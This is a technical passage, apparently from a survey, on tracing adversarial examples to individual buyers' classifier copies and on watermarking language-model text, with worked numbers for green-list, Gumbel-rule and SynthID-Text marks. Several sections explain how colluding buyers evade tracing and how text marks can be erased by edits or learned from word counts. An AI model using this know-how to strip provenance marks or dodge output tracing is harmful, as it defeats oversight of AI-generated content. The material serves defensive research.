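| HopSkipJump | 0.05 | 314 | 686 | 93.0 | 95.2 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.10 | 746 | 254 | 90.2 | 97.5 |
| HopSkipJump | 0.15 | 892 | 108 | 75.0 | 97.3 |
| QEBA | 0.05 | 692 | 308 | 81.8 | 94.4 |
| QEBA | 0.10 | 682 | 318 | 90.9 | 97.1 |
| QEBA | 0.15 | 658 | 342 | 94.2 | 98.0 |

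(The overall HopSkipJump figures for 0.10 and 0.15 appear the other way round in their main results.)

At a weight of 0.15, the overall tracing rates for the two attacks are less than a percentage point apart, but the rates on transferable pictures are 75 percent for HopSkipJump and 94 percent for the other attack. HopSkipJump's overall rate is high because 892 of its 1,000 pictures fooled only one copy and were certain to be traced. Of the remaining 108, 81 were traced to their source.

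In the road-sign case, the lower figure is the relevant one. Other makers' cars misread the sign, so the picture on it must have transferred. If the attacker used HopSkipJump, the seller should expect to name the right buyer about three times in four. (With only 108 pictures, chance alone could shift this estimate by about four points either way.)

A heavier tracer was still useful against HopSkipJump, because far fewer pictures transferred. Out of every 1,000 examples, the number that both fooled another copy and escaped tracing fell from 48 at a weight of 0.05 to 25 at 0.10, and was 27 at 0.15. The pictures that still transfer at high weights are probably those that the attack pushed a long way across C's boundary, and these carry little of the tracer's pattern. With QEBA, about a third of the pictures transferred at every weight, and a heavier tracer made them easier to trace.

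### Attractors: small scores with steep slopes

The limit of 2α depends on the size of the tracer's scores, while an attacker follows their slope. A component whose scores are small but steep can therefore affect attacks strongly and ordinary labels only weakly. Zhang, Chang and Lee (2020) built such a component from a watermark decoder in *Detection and Recovery of Adversarial Attacks with Injected Attractors*.

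We can think of the score for "stop" as the height of a landscape in which every point is a possible picture. An ordinary classifier's landscape is fairly smooth, and an attacker who starts at a stop sign moves downhill until the label changes. Attractors are bumps and holes scattered across it. An attacker who follows the slope ends up in a nearby hole, or on a nearby bump if the aim is to raise a score.

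In the formal definition, a point x₀ is an attractor if it has a surrounding region, called its basin, in which every picture x satisfies

cos(∇L(x), x₀ − x) > 1 − ε

L is the quantity the attacker is trying to change, and ∇L(x) is the direction in which L rises fastest at x. When ε is small, following the gradient leads almost directly to the attractor.

To make the bumps and holes, Zhang, Chang and Lee assigned each class a hidden bit pattern and added a score for how closely the picture matches it. An attacker who lowers the total for "stop" then also lowers the match with the pattern for "stop". The match depends on fine differences in pixel values. With a step size of 3 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, a pixel value of 1.5, 7.5 or 13.5 represents a 0, and 4.5, 10.5 or 16.5 represents a 1. Changing a pixel by three levels, which nobody would notice, can turn a perfect match into the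 worst possible one, so the score rises and falls repeatedly over very short distances.

On 10,000 handwritten digits, the pattern scores were much smaller than the classifier's own scores, but their slopes were much larger. On CIFAR-10, accuracy on ordinary pictures fell only from 90.1 to 90.0 percent. The attractors did more to redirect attacks than to prevent them. DeepFool, a white-box attack that moves a picture toward the nearest decision boundary, changed the label in 99.5 percent of attempts on CIFAR-10. But the pictures it produced matched the hidden patterns unusually well or unusually badly, which let a detector catch 98.1 percent of them at a false positive rate of 5 percent.

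Zhang and colleagues later gave every buyer's copy its own set of bumps and holes. They measured the replication rate, the share of successful adversarial examples from one copy that also fool another, for two kinds of attractor. One used a single random pattern per class, and the other used the stepped scores. Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 pictures was similar, at 94.3 and 94.5 percent, but the replication rate under the HopSkipJump attack was 47.7 percent with the single patterns and 2.5 percent with the stepped scores. The single patterns create few attractors, and some pictures are out of reach of all of them. Sellers who get poor results at a weight that keeps accuracy acceptable may therefore gain more from improving the component than from increasing its weight.

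### Which part of the network an attack changes

When a copy adds two components together, the seller can divide any change in its score exactly. If an attack lowers the total for "stop" by 0.9, the seller can compute how much of the 0.9 came from C and how much from the attractor. (Attractor models then rescale the totals to add up to 1, so the division applies to the scores before rescaling.)

In *Adaptive Attractors*, Zhang, Fang and Chang plotted how much the original model and the attractor each contributed to the change in the correct class's score during attacks on 10,000 CIFAR-10 pictures. The successful attacks formed two clusters with few points in between, so most of each change came from one component. In the larger cluster, that component was the attractor. Zhang, Fang and Chang attribute the smaller cluster mainly to pictures that began close to the decision boundary, where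 an attacker can change the label through the original model alone.

With two clusters, many doctored pictures should carry a strong trace and some almost none, which fits the flat tracer responses behind Fang and colleagues' errors. If most attacks divided their effect evenly between the two components, nearly every picture would carry a moderate trace instead. An average contribution of, say, 80 percent from the attractor would therefore describe any single picture poorly.

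Such an exact division has limits as evidence. It works because the component is separate from C, so it would not work for a mark spread through weights that the whole network shares. The seller also needs the original picture to compute a change. Even then, the result shows which component the attack moved but does not identify the attacker.

### A weight that depends on the margin

A fixed weight applies equally to pictures that C labels with near certainty and pictures that it almost gets wrong. *Adaptive Attractors* instead sets the weight α separately for each picture. The weight is high when C's margin is small, close to zero when the margin is moderate, and high again when the margin is large.

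For large margins, the rule turns the 2α condition around. It starts from the picture's margin and finds the weight at which the label could first change:

μ = (highest score − second-highest score) / (max A(x) − min A(x))

The numerator uses the original classifier's scores, and A(x) is the list of attractor scores. The weight is α = μ(1 − ε), with a very small ε. Suppose the margin is 0.92 and the attractor scores run from 0.3 to 0.7. Then μ = 0.92/0.4 = 2.3, and with ε = 0.01 the weight is about 2.28. Even if the runner-up gets the highest attractor score and the top class gets the lowest, the attractor reduces the margin by only 0.91, so the label stays the same.

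This formula would give the tracer almost no weight near the boundary, where attackers tend to exploit the original model. Zhang, Fang and Chang therefore chose the weight there by experiment. They took the CIFAR-10 training pictures with margins from 0 to 0.1 and from 0.1 to 0.2, and raised the weight for each group until accuracy on that group had fallen by 0.5 percent on average. Few ordinary pictures have such small margins, so overall accuracy falls only slightly.

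A changing weight also makes the attacker's search harder. Most attacks take many small steps, and the loss landscape shifts as the margin shrinks. An attacker who avoids the attractors may circle in the middle of the U without reaching the boundary. Zhang, Chang and Lee warned against a weight that grows with the strength of the hidden pattern. Ordinary pictures hardly contain the pattern, so the weight would be near zero at the start of an attack and the attacker would follow C's slope. A weight based on the margin avoids this problem because ordinary pictures usually have large margins.

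The adaptive, U-shaped weight reduced accuracy less than a fixed weight did. On CIFAR-10, the original classifier was right 96.3 percent of the time, the version with a fixed weight 94.5 percent and the adaptive version 95.1 percent. On traffic signs, the figures were 95.8, 95.3 and 95.4 percent.

An adaptive weight also seems to make a copy harder to attack. HopSkipJump succeeded against the attacker's own CIFAR-10 copy 97.5 percent of the time with a fixed weight and 44.3 percent with an adaptive one. This comparison probably overstates the benefit, because *Adaptive Attractors* limits how much an attacker may change each picture, but its fixed-weight figures are identical to those Zhang and colleagues had published from attacks at default settings, with no such limit mentioned. For pictures that did fool the attacker's copy, the replication rate stayed at 2.5 percent under HopSkipJump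 and fell from 9.2 to 4.3 percent under GeoDA, another label-only attack. Zhang, Fang and Chang didn't test whether an adaptive weight helps a seller trace the pictures that still fool a copy.

### When buyers combine their copies

So far each attacker has had one copy. Several buyers may collude, or one buyer may purchase copies under several names. If n of them average their copies' scores, they get

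C(x) + (α/n)(T₁(x) + … + Tₙ(x))

With n colluders, C keeps its full weight while each tracer's weight falls to α/n. If the tracers act in unrelated directions, their combined effect also shrinks, roughly in proportion to 1/√n. Two colluders reduce each tracer's weight from 0.15 to 0.075. To compensate, the seller would have to double α to 0.30, which would put every picture with a margin below 0.60 at risk.

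Zhang and colleagues tested an attack of this kind on attractors. They averaged the outputs of the colluders' copies, ran DeepFool on the average, kept only the pictures that fooled every colluder's copy, and tried those on a victim's copy. This is a harsh test because it assumes that the colluders have reconstructed their networks' weights. With a fixed attractor weight, the success rate rose linearly with the number of colluders. A picture that fools many differently marked copies probably exploits a weakness in the original model, which every copy contains.

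*Adaptive Attractors* reports that the attack success rate levelled off at about 15 percent on CIFAR-10 with the U-shaped weight, even with forty colluding copies. Zhang, Fang and Chang also modified the label-only Boundary attack so that the picture had to fool all the colluders' copies at every step. Its success rate grew much more slowly against adaptive copies than against fixed-weight ones. But the attack couldn't handle more than ten copies on CIFAR-10 or eight on traffic signs, and the researchers couldn't tell whether the rate was levelling off or still rising slowly.

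Tracing is much less accurate when even two buyers collude. Fang and colleagues applied the Boundary attack to two CIFAR-10 ResNet18 copies in turn until both copies misclassified the image, and used four more copies as victims. Tracing accuracy fell from 98.0 to 50.0 percent. They don't state whether naming either colluder counted as correct. If it did, guessing among the six copies would be right a third of the time, so the tracers did only modestly better than chance.

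They restored the rate to 97.5 percent by also varying C, training six versions of the classifier with an extra objective that makes the versions' slopes point in different directions. The two colluders' copies then no longer share a classifier with the victims' copies, so a picture that fools both may fail on the rest, and the seller can narrow the search by trying it on every copy. The result is promising, but it comes from one dataset, one attack and one pair of colluders. The method also loses the main advantage of permuted tracers, that the seller trains everything once. Zhang and colleagues needed about 3,800 seconds to train one VGG-19 classifier on CIFAR-10, and they point out that the time needed to train models jointly to differ grows with the square of the number of models. This would be practical for a seller with five buyers, but probably not for one with five hundred.

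Buyers who can read their copies' weights have the easier option of averaging those weights directly, which requires no training data and little computation. In *BlackCATT*, Rodríguez-Lois and colleagues did this with two copies from a group of 20 participants in federated learning. The merged model remained accurate at its ordinary task, but it gave far fewer of the prearranged answers that identified each participant. In response, the researchers added a term to the training objective that prepares the marks for such merging, and they assigned the answers with collusion-resistant codes. A seller could in principle train tracers against simulated collusion too, but Fang and colleagues didn't try it.

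### Choosing α

A seller with a trained classifier and tracer could choose the weight as follows.

1. Set a limit on lost accuracy. Fang and colleagues kept to about one percentage point, but a seller of road-sign classifiers may want a stricter limit for stop signs than for parking signs.
2. Run C on ordinary pictures that it didn't see in training and record the margins. For each candidate α, the share of pictures that C labels correctly with a margin below 2α is the most accuracy that any tracer could cost.
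3. Measure the actual accuracy of several copies at each candidate weight, and discard the weights that exceed the limit.
4. Attack one copy at each remaining weight, using several methods that include one like SurFree. Calculate the tracing rate on transferable pictures separately, and keep attacking until there are several hundred of them.
5. Repeat the attacks with two or more copies working together.
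6. Choose the smallest weight that gives an acceptable tracing rate under the worst of these attacks. If no weight does, change the tracer or vary C, because a heavier tracer would break the accuracy limit.

For the CIFAR-10 ResNet18 classifier, this could well lead to a weight of 0.10. At that weight, the overall tracing rate is above 97 percent for three of the four attacks. Fang and colleagues report the rate on transferable pictures only for QEBA and HopSkipJump, and it is about 90 percent for both. At 0.15, the transferable rate rises to 94 percent under QEBA but drops to 75 percent under HopSkipJump. A seller worried about collusion would need to vary C at either weight.

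## Marking text as a language model writes it

The simplest text watermark works much like a tracer: it adds a secret pattern to a language model's logits, once for every token.

In most text watermarks, the software computes a random-looking seed from the key and the last few tokens, called the context. A sampling rule uses the seed to pick the next token. The detector recomputes the seeds from the key and the text, so it needs neither the model nor the prompt.

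### The green list

Kirchenbauer, Geiping and colleagues (2023), in *A Watermark for Large Language Models*, split the vocabulary into a green list and a red list and made the model favour green tokens. At each step, the software does the following:

1. It computes the model's logits as usual.
2. It feeds the key and the context into a hash function, which scrambles them into a seed that is always the same for the same input.
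3. It uses the seed to shuffle the vocabulary, and colours a share γ of the tokens green and the rest red.
4. It adds a constant δ to the logit of every green token.
5. It applies softmax and draws the next token at random.

A new context gives a new colouring, so a word that is green in one sentence may be red in the next.

In the earlier weather example, the model gave "overcast" a probability of 72 percent, "grey" 27 and "windy" 1. With δ = 2, a green token's odds against a red one rise by a factor of e², or about 7.4. If only "overcast" is green, its probability rises to 95 percent. If only "grey" is green, the probability of "overcast" falls to 26 percent. Averaged over the eight ways of colouring the three words, "overcast" has a probability of 66 percent, so the green list is not distortion-free, because it makes the most likely word a little rarer.

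Kirchenbauer and colleagues also describe a stricter rule that bars red tokens. Sixteen tokens are then enough to detect the mark, but the model can't write "Obama" after "Barack" if "Obama" happens to be red. Adding a constant to the green tokens' logits avoids this problem. Even if every other token is green, a red token with an original probability of 99.9 percent still has a probability of 99.3 percent.

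To test a passage of T tokens, the detector recomputes the colours, counts the green tokens, G, and calculates the usual z-score, with γ as the chance of a match by luck:

z = (G − γT) / √(Tγ(1 − γ))

Suppose that γ = 0.5 and δ = 2, and the model spreads its probability evenly over many tokens. Green tokens start with half the probability. Adding δ multiplies their weight by e², or about 7.39, so their share becomes 7.39 / (7.39 + 1), or 88 percent. A marked passage of 200 tokens then has about 176 green tokens, compared with about 100 in unmarked text of the same length.

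z = (176.2 − 100) / √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 76.2 / 7.07 ≈ 10.8

Kirchenbauer and colleagues treat text as marked when z is above 4, which requires at least 129 green tokens out of 200. Unmarked text would pass this threshold by chance about 3 times in 100,000.

Models rarely spread their probability so evenly. Kirchenbauer and colleagues generated about 500 news passages of 200 tokens with OPT-1.3B, a small open model, and found an average of 159.5 green tokens, which gives a z-score of 8.4. Their detector caught 98.4 percent of the passages, including all of the 375 with the highest entropy. One of the passages it missed reproduced a news story almost word for word and had a z-score of −1.1.

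To keep repeated phrases from inflating the score, Kirchenbauer and colleagues recommend counting each one only once.

### Drawing tokens with keyed random numbers

A designer can also leave the model's probabilities alone and replace the random numbers that the software uses to draw tokens. Aaronson outlined this idea in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, while working at OpenAI.

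*A Statistical Framework of Watermarks for Large Language Models* (Li, Ruan and colleagues, 2024) illustrates watermarking with a model that has only two tokens, 0 and 1. Suppose the model gives 0 a probability of 70 percent. The software normally draws a random number between 0 and 1, then writes 0 if the number is at most 0.7 and 1 otherwise. To mark the text, it computes the number from the key and the context instead. The text still looks like the usual mixture of 0s and 1s to a reader without the key, but a detector with the key can recompute the numbers and find that the 1s tend to go with high numbers and the 0s with low ones.

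For a full vocabulary, Aaronson gave his rule on the podcast AXRP (2023). The key and the context assign every token i a number rᵢ between 0 and 1, and the software picks the token with the highest value of

rᵢ^(1/pᵢ)

where pᵢ is the token's probability. Researchers call this the Gumbel rule, after a standard sampling method. Here it is applied to the weather example, with invented keyed numbers:

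| Token | Probability p | Keyed number r | r^(1/p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0.72 | 0.50 | 0.38 |
| grey | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| windy | 0.01 | 0.95 | 0.006 |

The software writes "grey". "Windy" has the highest keyed number, but raising 0.95 to the power of 100 gives only about 0.006. An unlikely token can be chosen only if its number is extremely close to 1.

Averaged over keys, each token still wins with exactly its original probability. To see why, call a token's final value s. A token with probability p gets a value below s when its keyed number is below s^p, which happens with probability s^p. For token 1 to win with the value s, two things must happen together:

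- Token 1 must get the value s, which has a probability density of p₁s^(p₁ − 1).
- Every other token must get a lower value, which has a probability of s^p₂ × s^p₃ × …

The product is p₁s^(p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + … − 1). The probabilities add up to 1, so the exponent is zero and the product is p₁. It is the same for every s between 0 and 1, so token 1's total chance of winning is p₁.

The detector can't compute the probabilities, because it has neither the model nor the prompt. But it can recompute the keyed number r for each token in the passage and add up Aaronson's score:

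S = Σ −ln(1 − r)

In unmarked text, r is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each token then adds 1 to the score on average, with a standard deviation of 1, so a score of S over T tokens has a z-score of (S − T)/√T. In marked text, the chosen tokens tend to have high values of r. A token that the model was certain to write adds 1 on average, as in unmarked text, but a token with a probability of one half adds 1.5 and one with a probability of one quarter adds 2.08. If the model chooses among four equally likely words at each of 200 steps, the average score is 417. Unmarked text of the same length would score 200 on average, with a standard deviation of 14, so z is about 15.

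Li and colleagues proved that Aaronson's score is not the most powerful one that can be computed from these numbers, and derived a better formula. *On the Empirical Power of Goodness-of-Fit Tests in Watermark Detection* (2025) uses such summed scores as a baseline for tests that compare the full distribution of the numbers with the uniform distribution in unmarked text. *Reference-Null Calibrated Thresholds for E-Processes with Applications to Conformal Martingales* (2026) treats each token's 1 − r as a separate p-value and applies its detection procedures to sequences of 700 tokens.

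### When the same context comes up twice

The proof for the Gumbel rule covers one token at a time and averages over keys. But a provider may use one key for a long time, and with that key the same context always gives the same keyed numbers.

Suppose a story contains the words "and the streets seemed" twice, and each time the model gives "quiet" and "still" a probability of one half each as the next word. Without a mark, "quiet" appears in both places with a probability of one quarter. Under the Gumbel rule, the second choice always repeats the first, so this probability rises to one half. The rule thus preserves the probabilities for each choice alone but changes them for the pair. In a long passage, such repetition can make the model produce the same words in a loop. A user who resends a prompt also gets the same answer every time. Aaronson suggested mixing in some truly random draws,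 which makes the answers vary but weakens the mark.

*Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs* (Dathathri, See and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several guarantees that researchers had all called distortion-free. The weakest is that a single token, averaged over seeds, has the same probability as in the original model. A stronger guarantee covers a whole response, and still stronger ones cover several responses together.

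A method called repeated context masking extends the weakest guarantee to the stronger ones. The software keeps a list of the contexts it has already used. When one comes up again, the software draws the next token with ordinary random numbers and leaves it unmarked. If the software clears the list after every response, the guarantee covers one response at a time. Keeping the list longer extends the guarantee to more responses, but the software must store more contexts and leave more tokens unmarked.

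A longer context repeats less often, but it makes the mark easier to damage by editing. If the context is four tokens long, changing one token alters its own score and the seeds for the next four, so replacing every fifth token could erase the whole pattern. With a context of one token, an edit affects only two scores, but an attacker who collects enough text can work out much of the colouring by counting which words tend to follow which. Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest a context of two or three tokens for their basic method. Aaronson used a context of four tokens, as did Dathathri and colleagues.

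### SynthID-Text and its tournament

SynthID-Text, a Google DeepMind method described by Dathathri and colleagues, picks each token by a knockout tournament among tokens drawn from the model's own probabilities. For each round, or layer, the key and the context give every token in the vocabulary a score of 0 or 1, called a g-value, and these scores decide the matches.

With three layers, the software draws eight tokens, and the same token may appear several times. Suppose that in the weather example it draws "overcast" five times and "grey" three times, and that the g-values are as follows:

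| Token | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The software pairs the tokens at random. In the first layer, three of the pairs might match "overcast" against "grey", and the fourth "overcast" against itself. "Grey" wins its three matches because it has the higher g-value in that layer, which leaves three copies of "grey" and one of "overcast". In the second layer, "overcast" beats one "grey", and the other two copies of "grey" are paired together. In the final, "grey" beats "overcast", so the software writes "grey". If two different tokens have the same g-value, the software picks the winner at random.

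The tournament can select only words drawn from the model's own probabilities. Anthropic, which marks Claude's text with a version of SynthID-Text, gives the example of "nubilous", an obscure synonym for "overcast" that the watermark wouldn't make Claude choose.

When two tokens compete in each match, the tournament is distortion-free for single tokens. If both are the same token, that token wins. If they differ, each is equally likely across keys to have the higher g-value. Suppose "overcast" has a probability of 72 percent and "grey" has 28 percent. One layer raises "overcast" to 92 percent if only "overcast" has a g-value of 1, lowers it to 52 percent if only "grey" does, and leaves it unchanged if they tie. Averaged over keys, the probability of "overcast" remains exactly 72 percent.

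Matches with more than two competitors leave a stronger mark but change the words' average probabilities. Suppose a match has two entries of "overcast" and one of "grey". "Overcast" should win two times in three. But both of its entries share one g-value, so "grey" has the higher score as often as "overcast". "Overcast" has a two-thirds chance only when the scores tie, so it wins seven times in twelve overall. Across all possible matches, one layer with three competitors lowers its probability from 72 to 70 percent. A provider can accept this distortion in exchange for easier detection. Dathathri and colleagues used the two-competitor version for Gemini and masked repeated contexts within each response.

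The experiments generally used 30 layers. A literal tournament of that depth would need more than a billion draws for each token, but the software can calculate the winner's probabilities directly. If the tokens with a g-value of 1 have a total probability of q, one layer multiplies the probability of each of them by 2 − q and the probability of every other token by 1 − q. The software repeats this for each layer and draws one token at the end.

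The simplest detector recomputes the g-values of every token in the passage and takes their mean:

Score = (sum of all g-values) / (layers × tokens)

The word "grey" in the three-layer example contributes g-values of 1, 0 and 1. With 30 layers, a passage of 200 tokens has 6,000 g-values, which average 0.5 in unmarked text. If the g-values are independent, the standard deviation of their mean is 0.0065, so a mean of only 0.53 gives a z-score of about 4.6.

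Deeper layers add less evidence. *More Haste, Less Speed* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proved that, on average, each layer of a distortion-free mark reduces the remaining entropy or leaves it unchanged. For example, after one layer has raised the probability of "overcast" to 92 percent, less choice remains for the next. A detector can therefore give more weight to the early layers. For most of their results, Dathathri and colleagues used a Bayesian detector, which learns from marked and unmarked examples how to convert the g-values into a probability that the text is marked.

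In tests with the same contexts and the same masking, SynthID-Text was easier to detect than the Gumbel rule in passages of equal length. The advantage was largest at low temperatures and smaller when entropy was high. SynthID-Text also kept more variety between responses at the same detection rate. In *Theory and AI Alignment*, Aaronson called Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text "extremely similar" to his own Gumbel rule, which OpenAI prototyped but never released.

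### Why facts, code and short passages carry little signal

The signal of all three methods depends strongly on entropy. The table gives the average signal per token for three kinds of choice, using δ = 2 and γ = 0.5 for the green list and a single layer for SynthID-Text.

| Model's probabilities | Green tokens (%) | Gumbel score | SynthID g-values of 1 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One token at 99.9% | 50 | 1.01 | 50 |
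| "Overcast" 72%, "grey" 27%, "windy" 1% | 68 | 1.49 | 60 |
| Four tokens at 25% each | 81 | 2.08 | 69 |
| Unmarked text | 50 | 1.00 | 50 |

Raschka's *How Claude’s Text Watermarking Works* gives the example of a sentence about the capital of Germany. Nearly every entrant in a SynthID tournament for the next word is "Berlin", so the g-values have almost no effect on which word is chosen.

For Shannon entropy, the measure introduced earlier, Chen and colleagues give an upper limit on SynthID's signal, but the exact signal of one layer depends on a slightly different quantity. They show that the expected share of 1s is

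3/4 − (1/4) Σ pᵢ²

The sum is the probability that two draws from the model give the same token. If the tokens match, the winner has a 50% chance of a g-value of 1. If they differ, the chance is 75%, because the winner scores 0 only when both tokens do. When one token is certain to be drawn, the sum is 1 and the share is 50%, the same as in unmarked text.

Code combines nearly forced tokens with a few free ones. After the start of a loop that adds up a list, the next symbols are almost fixed, but a comment can be worded in many ways. A quotation the model has memorised also has low entropy, although its words may look unusual to a reader.

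When a model proofreads a text, most of the words still come from the person who wrote it. Suppose the model returns a 1,000-token essay in which it chose only 30 tokens. Even if 88 percent of those 30 are green, the essay has about 511 green tokens, compared with 500 expected by chance. The z-score is 0.7, which is far too low to detect the watermark.

The z-score grows more slowly than the passage. If a passage becomes four times as long, the number of extra green tokens also quadruples, but the standard deviation only doubles, so the z-score doubles. With choices like those in the weather example, the average green-list passage reaches a z-score of 4 after about 120 tokens. With four equally likely words at each step, it reaches 4 after about 42 tokens. If the mark raises the share of green tokens only from 50 to 51 percent, it takes 40,000 tokens.

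Aaronson proved a similar result for the Gumbel rule. The number of tokens needed grows with 1/H², where H is the average entropy per token, so text with half the entropy must be about four times as long. Lowering the permitted error rate adds much less length, since the number of tokens grows only with the logarithm of 1 divided by that rate.

Chen and colleagues measured how passage length affects the detection of SynthID-Text marks, using Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, they detected 75.1 percent of marked passages with 150 tokens and 93.8 percent of those with 250. At the stricter rate of 0.001 percent, they detected 61.9 and 83.5 percent.

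These figures may not hold for other models. Dathathri and colleagues note that larger and more advanced models tend to be more certain of their next token, and that training on human feedback can make them more certain still. A minimum length that works for one model may therefore be too short for its successor. A provider should measure detection again for each new model and for different kinds of text, including code.

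### Marks that users can't detect without the key

A user who studies many responses can notice even a distortion-free mark. With the Gumbel rule, for example, someone who sends the same prompt ten times can see that the answers never vary. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) sets a stricter standard. A tester has access to either the original model or the marked one but doesn't know which. The tester may send many prompts and choose each one based on earlier answers. The mark is undetectable if no efficient method lets the tester identify the model noticeably more often than by guessing.

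This standard also protects the quality of the answers. If users could see that marked answers were worse, they could tell the marked model from the unmarked one.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir's method starts each response with ordinary random draws and adds up how surprising the chosen tokens are. A token with probability p adds −log₂ p bits, which they call its empirical entropy. In the weather example, "overcast" adds about 0.5 bits and "grey" about 1.9. Once the total is high enough, the software uses the key and the text so far as a seed for marking later tokens. If a prompt permits only one answer, the total stays too low and the software never marks the response.

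Waiting for enough accumulated surprise before marking solves the problem of repeated contexts. Four common words may recur in thousands of responses, but a long, unpredictable stretch of text is extremely unlikely to recur. However, the opening stays unmarked. If the designer required 128 bits and the text averaged 0.93 bits per token, as in the weather example, marking would begin after about 140 tokens.

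The proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that a computer can evaluate easily but can't reverse in practical time. Much of modern cryptography depends on the same assumption, although nobody has proved it. The proof also assumes that the tester has limited computing power and no access to the key. *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* (2025) shows that an undetectable mark can also be based on the assumed difficulty of sparse LPN, a problem that involves solving equations with random errors.

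Christ and colleagues guarantee undetectability and a very low false positive rate without making assumptions about the model or the text, but they guarantee detection only for passages with enough empirical entropy. They also prove that, under certain assumptions, an attacker can remove any undetectable watermark.

*Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata* points out that both the green list and the Gumbel rule are detectable by this standard. SynthID-Text probably is too in its usual configuration, because it reduces the variety between responses. A guarantee that covers one response at a time may be enough for a provider that mainly wants to preserve the quality of each answer. The stricter standard matters more if users must be unable to tell whether a mark is present.

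### Models that don't write from left to right

All these methods compute a seed from tokens the model has already written. A diffusion language model starts with a row of blank positions and fills in several at a time, in any order. It may fill in the tenth word before the ninth, so the software lacks the full context needed to compute the tenth word's seed.

Gloaguen, Staab and colleagues (2025), in *Watermarking Diffusion Language Models*, found that marking only the words whose context is already complete leaves too few marked words for reliable detection. They instead adapted the green list in two ways.

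They used the model's own predictions for the missing context. Suppose the model gives the blank before "breeze" a 70 percent chance of being "light" and a 30 percent chance of being "gentle". If "breeze" is green after "light" and red after "gentle", "breeze" gets 70 percent of the usual boost. They also favoured words that are likely to make their neighbours green. If more of the likely next words are green after "light" than after "gentle", the software also raises the logit of "light". The context can include the word that follows, since the model may fill that in first.

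The detector needs no changes, because it recomputes the colours and counts the green tokens in the finished text. Gloaguen and colleagues detected more than 99 percent of marked passages at a false positive rate of 1 percent, with little loss of quality. A simpler alternative uses one fixed green list for every position, which works whatever order the model generates tokens in, but Gloaguen and colleagues consider it much less secure. An attacker could learn the list by counting which words the model uses unusually often.

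## Setting the strength of a text mark and measuring its cost

A provider that marks text has to choose the mark's strength, just as the road-sign seller had to choose α. For the green list, the strength is δ, the constant that the software adds to every green token's logit.

### The green-list bias at different strengths

In the earlier example, where half the vocabulary is green and the model spreads its probability evenly, the average z-score for 200 tokens was 10.8 at δ = 2. The share of green tokens is e^δ / (e^δ + 1), so the average z-score falls to 6.5 at δ = 1 and 3.5 at δ = 0.5. With a threshold of 4, the detector would catch about 28 percent of such passages at δ = 0.5 and more than 99 percent at δ = 1 and δ = 2.

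Real text also contains steps with almost no choice, and the bias does its damage there. Suppose a model is adding up a bill. It gives the right digit a probability of 95 percent and a wrong digit 5 percent. If the wrong digit is green and the right one is red, the wrong digit's probability becomes

0.05e^δ / (0.05e^δ + 0.95)

At δ = 2, this is 0.37 / 1.32, or 28 percent. The opposite colouring is equally likely and lowers the wrong digit's probability to 0.7 percent, but that 4-point fall offsets only a small part of the 23-point rise. The last column of the table averages over all four ways of colouring the two digits.

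| δ | Green tokens in 200 | Average z | Wrong digit when only it is green (%) | Wrong digit on average (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
| 0.5 | 124 | 3.5 | 8.0 | 5.3 |
| 1 | 146 | 6.5 | 12.5 | 6.1 |
| 2 | 176 | 10.8 | 28.0 | 9.7 |

A calculation with five such steps is entirely correct 77 percent of the time without a mark, 73 percent at δ = 1 and 60 percent at δ = 2. A reader would notice nothing odd about the wording of the wrong answers.

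### Changing the strength of a distortion-free mark

Distortion-free marks avoid this average loss. Depending on the key, one layer of SynthID-Text can raise the probability of the wrong digit from 5 percent to 9.75 percent or lower it to 0.25 percent, but the average over keys stays at 5 percent. The provider can still make the mark stronger or weaker by changing the number of layers, the temperature or the strength of each layer.

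Extra layers can make detection worse, because each one uses up some of the entropy. On Mistral-7B, Chen and colleagues detected 85.5 percent of 250-token passages with 25 full-strength layers and 83.2 percent with 30, at a false positive rate of 0.01 percent.

A higher temperature strengthens any of these marks, but it also changes the answers directly. *TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) measured both effects for Meta's text watermark, a version of the Gumbel rule. Raising the temperature from 0.6 to 1.0 lowered the average accuracy of unmarked Qwen 3.5-27B on 12 benchmarks from 70.6 to 69.3 percent. At either temperature, adding the mark changed the average by no more than 0.2 points. A provider that raises the temperature to make its mark easier to detect may therefore lose more accuracy from the temperature than from the mark.

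To change the strength of a single layer, Chen and colleagues mixed the marked probabilities with the original ones:

new probabilities = λ × marked + (1 − λ) × original

λ sets the layer's effect, from none at λ = 0 to full at λ = 1. The mixture is still distortion-free. With 30 layers, lowering λ from 1 to 0.8 improved detection, even though it weakened each layer's effect. At a false positive rate of 0.1 percent, the share of 150-token passages detected rose from 75.1 to 79.7 percent on Llama-3.2-3B and from 73.1 to 78.8 percent on Mistral-7B.

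In the weather example, "overcast" has a probability of 72 percent and "grey" 28 percent, which gives an entropy of 0.855 bits. A full-strength layer raises the share of g-values of 1 from 50 to 60.1 percent and uses 0.079 bits of entropy on average over keys. At λ = 0.8, the share is 58.1 percent and the layer uses 0.049 bits. The weaker layer therefore produces a fifth less signal but uses 38 percent less entropy, which leaves more for later layers.

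Saving entropy for later layers helps less when there are few of them. Chen and colleagues tested this on Llama with MCMark, another distortion-free mark that can have several layers. With one layer, they detected 86.6 percent of passages at full strength and 77.1 percent at λ = 0.8. With five layers, they detected 91.8 percent at full strength and 93.7 percent at λ = 0.8. Detection was best at about λ = 0.8, but they used only models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, so a provider with a larger model would have to find its own best value.

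### Repeated answers to the same question

A distortion-free mark can make a set of answers worse even when it leaves each answer as good as before. Suppose a hundred people ask the model for the digit in the bill. Without a mark, about five of them get the wrong digit. Under the Gumbel rule with one key, everyone gets the same digit, so all hundred are right or all hundred are wrong. Taking a majority vote over several attempts doesn't help either, because every attempt gives the same digit.

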